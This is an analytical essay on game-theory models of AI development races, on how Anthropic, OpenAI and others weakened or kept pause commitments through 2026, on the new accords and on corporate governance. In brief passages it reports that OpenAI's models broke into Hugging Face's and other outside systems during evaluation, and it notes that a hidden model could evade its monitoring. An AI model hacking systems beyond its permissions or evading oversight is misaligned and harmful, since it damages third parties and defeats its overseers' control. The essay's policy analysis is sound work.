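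*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning a prize. The incentive to loosen them is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players. When the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, the danger is greatest with two players.

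The two results differ because the models make different assumptions. In Polborn's model, caution doesn't directly reduce a player's payoff, and a player's choice affects the danger only if that player is the least careful. In the later model, safety and speed draw on the same budget. That seems closer to how AI companies work, since safety and capability research use the same chips, so I put more weight on the finding that extra firms add risk.

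In both models, a lone developer would be more careful than two competitors. Polborn also finds that the most reckless player determines everyone's level of caution. A player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match theirs. If a technical lead is almost certain to decide the contest, all the players drop their restrictions entirely, even if they value winning far less than avoiding a catastrophe.

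Competition can occasionally slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay deployment to learn from what happens to its rivals' systems, but that the advantage of moving first can also lead firms to deploy too early.

### When rivals would choose to slow down

In most of these models, each firm chooses its level of caution once, but a real company can slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race of this kind between two firms.

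At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, regardless of which firm pushed the frontier past the threshold.

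At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Suppose the firms are level, exactly on the safety threshold, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If both pace themselves at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. With a discount rate r, the two plans are worth the following multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

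Joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Joint racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Joint pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the hazard that the firms avoid, and the right side is the profit growth that they give up.

For example, let α be 50% a year, β 30%, r 30% and g one half. Profits then grow by 20% a year with racing and 10% with pacing, and the two strategies are worth the same at a hazard of 10% a year. Pacing is worth five years of current profit whether the hazard is 5% or 15%, while racing is worth 6.7 years at 5% and four years at 15%.

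Two firms that could sign a binding contract would need only this comparison. Without a contract, each firm must decide what to do given what it expects from the other. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities, shown here with the boundaries from the example:

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
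| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 10% to 25% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 25% | Pacing only |

The upper boundary is higher than the break-even point because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. If the rival slows too, the firm recovers (1 − g)β of that loss.

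At hazards between 10% and 25%, both firms would be better off pacing, and neither would want to speed up if it trusted the other to keep pacing. They can sustain this if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better to race too. The loss from misplaced trust can be small. In a numerical example by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced.

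Because these firms care only about their own profits, they may choose far too little restraint to protect everyone else. The two firms in the example would still race at a hazard of 9% a year, which gives a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. Firms that counted some of the harm to the public would start pacing at lower hazards.

Pacing also becomes harder to start if safety research has fallen far behind. A leader well above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up while the hazard continued, and may prefer to keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 10% and 25% to 4% and 10%.

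### Why hidden models make restraint harder

A threat to resume racing works only if a firm can see that its rival has broken the agreement. Companies often use a new AI model internally for months before they release it. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals learn about a new capability only when its owner deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later.

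In the example with a hazard of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about 22 months. At a hazard of 11%, where the firms gain less from cooperating, the limit is four months. Outside evaluators working in each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden models pose no danger until deployment. This is optimistic, since a model that evades its monitoring could do harm inside the company first.

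In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this situation for firms that can only stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of capability, because the firm that stops first knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, each wants to stop second, and both may race until disaster. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops.

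Information therefore has opposite effects in the old and new models. In the old model's one-off race, learning that a rival is close only gives a company a reason to hurry. When the race is long, as in the new model, the company can also use information to check whether its rival is keeping a promise, and respond if it isn't.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI companies quantitatively during a "takeoff" period, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, and a company that finishes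 earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
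| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, which excludes harm to anyone else. Racing companies go much faster because each counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving early.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Gan also finds that a credible promise does not always slow rivals. They respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each surviving company keeps anyway. If it is smaller, they speed up.

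Putting more computing power into safety also reduces the risk less than one might expect. If every company raises the share it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls only to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, not to slow the race.

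These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then adjusted the reward for arriving early until the model produced that share. The calibration therefore shows how strong the reward would have to be if companies raced this hard, but it cannot show that real companies do.

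Different inputs change the results considerably. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize, the three companies take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. Delay helps only if safety research makes steady progress in the extra time. Without that progress, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies.

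### Is a race to the bottom likely?

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because all of them would have better options. Suppose two companies have cut safety so far that whoever wins has only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. If they are evenly matched, each has a 5% chance of winning without disaster. They could instead toss a coin, with the loser dropping out and the winner taking every precaution, which would raise each company's chance to nearly 50%. Ord also suggests partial agreements, such as agreeing to publish safety research.

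A reckless race wastes a lot of value, which gives companies a strong reason to negotiate. But if they agreed to settle the race with a coin toss, the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal, so somebody would have to enforce it. Competition law may also make it risky for rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products.

Rival states could pause AI development out of self-interest, without a deal, if they think the danger is great enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they are less concerned, both may want a pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. Racing is most likely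 when the two are nearly level and care more about losing the race than about a catastrophe.

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In that model, both competitors suffer the same harm from a catastrophe whichever of them deploys first, so a greater danger does not deter either one. The disagreement depends on whether one competitor's restraint lowers the total risk. Holding back achieves little if a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next month anyway. But if the rival might also hold back, or if the leader's system is the main source of danger, fear of disaster is a reason to slow down.

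Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that one team wins everything is also doubtful, because Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars from comparable models. Coming second is therefore valuable for now, but that could change if the leader's AI speeds up its own research so much that nobody can catch up.

Companies could also agree in advance that whoever wins the race will give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the original race model. If the winner gives away two thirds of the profits, and each company values the donations half as much as keeping the money, the effective enmity e falls by half. With two teams whose capabilities are public, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster would then fall from 42% to 23%. Bova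 and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous, though a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts might not pay.

### What people do in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simplified race. The rules given here come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models. In each round, each player chooses safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but may lose everything in a setback. The chance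 of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players' behaviour did not clearly differ between the 60% and 90% versions of the experiment. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first choice also predicted their later ones. These patterns come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation, but they fit the idea that people cut corners because they fear losing, not simply because they like risk.

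The rules may partly explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe choice wins the whole prize, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% version. The setback also hits only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hit everyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the pressure to keep up with a rival than about how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin both.

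## Have AI companies kept their safety promises when keeping them was costly?

Since 2023 AI companies have put many of their safety promises in writing, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new and see what the companies did once a promise became expensive to keep. Judging by the race models, restraint should be hardest to sustain when rivals are close behind and a company can't tell whether they will hold back too.

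### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe needed level 3 protections, and Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later. Anthropic (2023) committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

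Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

Anthropic applied the level 3 protections when it first had to, in May 2025. It built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and later judged that the cost to the company had been reasonable. But it also narrowed the standard that month, so that it no longer required security against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees. The argument is sensible, but because the company changed the standard just as it first applied, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or yielding to commercial pressure.

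The exception for rivals widened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | How rivals' behaviour could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
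| October 2024 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | To keep its existing safeguards, and to treat many stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model had strong safeguards and it did not |

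In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

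Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI, and no single company could put some of the strongest protections in place. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

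The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, though it said this was becoming harder to rule out. Had the model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this obligation. However, it had already done much of that work in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

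Anthropic kept its promise at level 3, where the burden was reasonable, and withdrew the general promise before the more demanding levels applied. It acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead. Its claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is also open to question, because in Gan's race model one company's restraint still made a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic could answer that its rivals would use the lead less carefully.

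Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and now publishes regular reports on overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better to be honest about that than to keep a promise the company won't follow. Their main worries are that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, that it mostly evaluates its own work, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

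The argument for honesty is persuasive but incomplete, because a public promise to pause would have been embarrassing to break, even if the company might have broken it in the end. Under the new policy, a company can publicly report that the risk is too high and deploy the model anyway without breaking a promise.

Anthropic strengthened the policy in one respect in April 2026, when it gave its trust the power to request an outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That month Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to pause, and the original promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

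### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI made its own promises conditional on rivals' behavior ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

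These conditions would stop OpenAI from loosening its rules in secret, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless developer can allow all of them to lower their standards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it would use other policies, including limits on the use of its tools for political campaigns, to handle the risk of AI persuading people.

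A company can also weaken a promise by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as High risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that only models that could also work alone for long periods needed the safeguards, which it believed this one could not do. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI had written the rule itself and then chosen the interpretation that required fewer safeguards.

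Two news reports from 2026 raise doubts about how OpenAI applied its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. If the second report is accurate, people at OpenAI saw the danger coming, but the company did not act on their warnings.

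### How nine companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades the safety practices of AI companies twice a year. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Their grades include these:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Preparation for existential risk |
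|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made their promises conditional on what competitors did. The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

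Google DeepMind weakened its promise to pause but extended its framework to more dangers, including models that manipulate people and models used only inside the company. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body in the company, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta published a fuller framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, but it also enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which makes a good whistleblowing policy less useful. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh. They also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and without one a company can follow its framework exactly and still release any model.

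Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades for transparency. Mistral also objects that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. But the finding about promises to pause depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents support it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the main examples of companies slowing down.

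### When companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The danger was therefore probably not just marketing, though the restriction also brought Anthropic plenty of publicity.

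The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of general sales. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not obviously require either the restriction or the safeguards. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a danger under assessment. Anthropic was therefore more careful about hacking than its written promises clearly required, two months after it had weakened them.

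Anthropic faced a harder test when it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Department of War. At first the company seemed to be risking only a contract worth up to $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The government went much further by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also deter private customers that do business with the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. One court has ruled largely for Anthropic and a higher one against it, so the company's legal protection remains uncertain.

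The refusal has already lasted longer than any other costly commitment in this record. The total loss is hard to estimate, but it did not stop Anthropic from listing its shares in November. Anthropic had also previously loosened the limit it was defending. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for other military work, including work reportedly linked to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

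On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some work because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives a second reason for concern: during an evaluation, the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

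*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which summarizes a later post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this hurt its competitive position. Customers were using Astra by October, so the pause probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than many months. The framework had some effect in this case. Its 2025 version requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

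OpenAI also accepted a continuing cost, since its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the company began to rewrite its framework just as the strictest level first applied to one of its models. It may have had good reasons, since the old rules had not prevented the breach. Anthropic's policy also started to change most where it was about to become expensive, so the new wording matters more than the fact that OpenAI revised its rules.

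No incident forced Anthropic into its six-week training delay of November 2026, and its policy no longer required it to pause. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The low figure is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't promised to wait. The delay may still be useful if it persuades another company to slow down or gives Anthropic time to fix a serious fault.

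### Promises that companies made together

Companies that weakened their promises because of rivals could take the obvious step of making the same promise at the same time. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Amodei publicly called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call. Endorsing it required little sacrifice, but it meant that the heads of four competing developers had publicly favoured going slower.

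All four of their companies, along with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Despite its name, the accord covers frontier AI in general. Its signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
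2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If the companies carry this out, it will fill two gaps the Future of Life Institute found in safety frameworks, which sometimes lacked truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. But the accord imposes no penalty, legal duty or limit on speed. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make further agreements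 easier.

The accord leaves out the promise the four largest American developers had weakened. A company could pass every audit and still train a more dangerous model as fast as it likes. An auditor can report that the safeguards are inadequate, but under the accord the company's own board decides how to respond.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. The agreement therefore gives the companies that signed little protection against being overtaken by Google or Meta,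 two major competitors.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to a shared promise about speed. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores over time. It has not yet proposed an exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.

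Anthropic replied within days with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work together. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. This public disagreement is useful because two companies can't hold each other to a limit until they agree on how to tell when one has passed it.

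### Why some promises held

The promises that companies failed to keep were mostly about the future. Anthropic gave up no sales in 2023 by promising to pause at some later level of danger, but the cost of keeping that promise became clearer over the next two years. Nearly all the restraint companies showed in 2026 came from decisions about a particular model or customer, made when the danger was already visible. Anthropic had seen what Mythos could do, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. People find it easier to justify a loss to their colleagues when they can point to the harm they are preventing.

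Written promises have therefore been a poor guide to what a company will do. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it held back Mythos in April and delayed training in November. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for dangerous models, yet the company allegedly ignored warnings before the break-in. Executives at both companies seem willing to slow down sometimes, but they want to choose when. That is more encouraging than if they always put profit first, but it leaves the public dependent on the judgement of a few people who profit from going faster.

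Clear limits also lasted longer than vague ones. Anthropic and the Department of War both understood what a ban on fully autonomous weapons meant, so the company could not quietly reinterpret it to save the contract. But whether a model is close to automating AI research is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic could not say with confidence. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of a rule the company had written itself. When a rule is open to interpretation, the people who want to release a model can usually find a reading that allows it.

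No developer has yet shown that it would hold back a model for a year while a rival sold an equally good one. The restrictions on releasing or training models in 2026 lasted from a few weeks to about two months. Anthropic carried out the level 3 protections because they were affordable. It also accepted a fight with its own government that it could have avoided, but that fight did not threaten its competitive position and may even have attracted some customers and staff. A long pause would give competitors the lead, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have cited this as their reason for making promises conditional.

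## Can a company's legal structure put safety above profit?

Executives who profit from releasing a model also decide whether it is safe to release. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to fix this by giving people without shares the power to choose the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

To stop a profitable but dangerous release, a company needs somebody with no financial stake who has the power to block it. That person must also learn of the danger in time, which is hard when the company runs the tests and writes the reports. The people who would lose money must not be able to remove or overrule that person. A legal structure can lack one of these protections for years without anyone noticing, because nobody relies on them until safety and profit conflict.

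### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed more money for computing power, so it set up a business that could take investment but stayed under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. That cap would limit their returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. The nonprofit's control mattered more, because the directors' duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity and only a minority of them could hold a financial stake.

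On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

OpenAI's board had all the formal power. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat. However, it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors could legally have refused to resign, but they would have been left with almost no staff.

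Altman's dismissal was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous release. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about product safety. The directors also explained their decision so badly that employees had little reason to support them. A board with evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more support. But this board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

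### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. State attorneys general oversee charities, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

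The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, so investors can now earn any amount. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out what the states had obtained in exchange:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
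- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- OpenAI must notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

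These terms are stronger on paper than anything Anthropic has, because they include an explicit veto and a public official outside the company who can go to court. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The agreement required only that two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board, and it gave OpenAI a year to comply. The Foundation also has a financial interest in profit, because it has more to give away when OpenAI's shares rise, although its directors do not keep the money.

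OpenAI's executives supported the pause in August 2026, so it did not show whether the committee could impose one against their wishes. Employees could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

OpenAI may soon have public shareholders as well. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in the same fortnight that they warned AI was advancing too fast to control. Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, so the state is at least willing to take the company to court.

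### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share that pays nothing but lets it choose most of the directors, currently four of seven, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus. The trustees can also remove those directors. Up to five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

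The trust cannot itself stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to sell, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the company could release the model before they found new directors.

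The trustees have some sources of information. Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). They can also request an outside review of its risk reports. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold seats that the trust fills, so the trust's appointees should be among the first directors to hear of a problem.

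In practice, the trust's majority has been fragile. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. During that time, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees had the power to fill the vacancy, so they were partly responsible for losing the majority.

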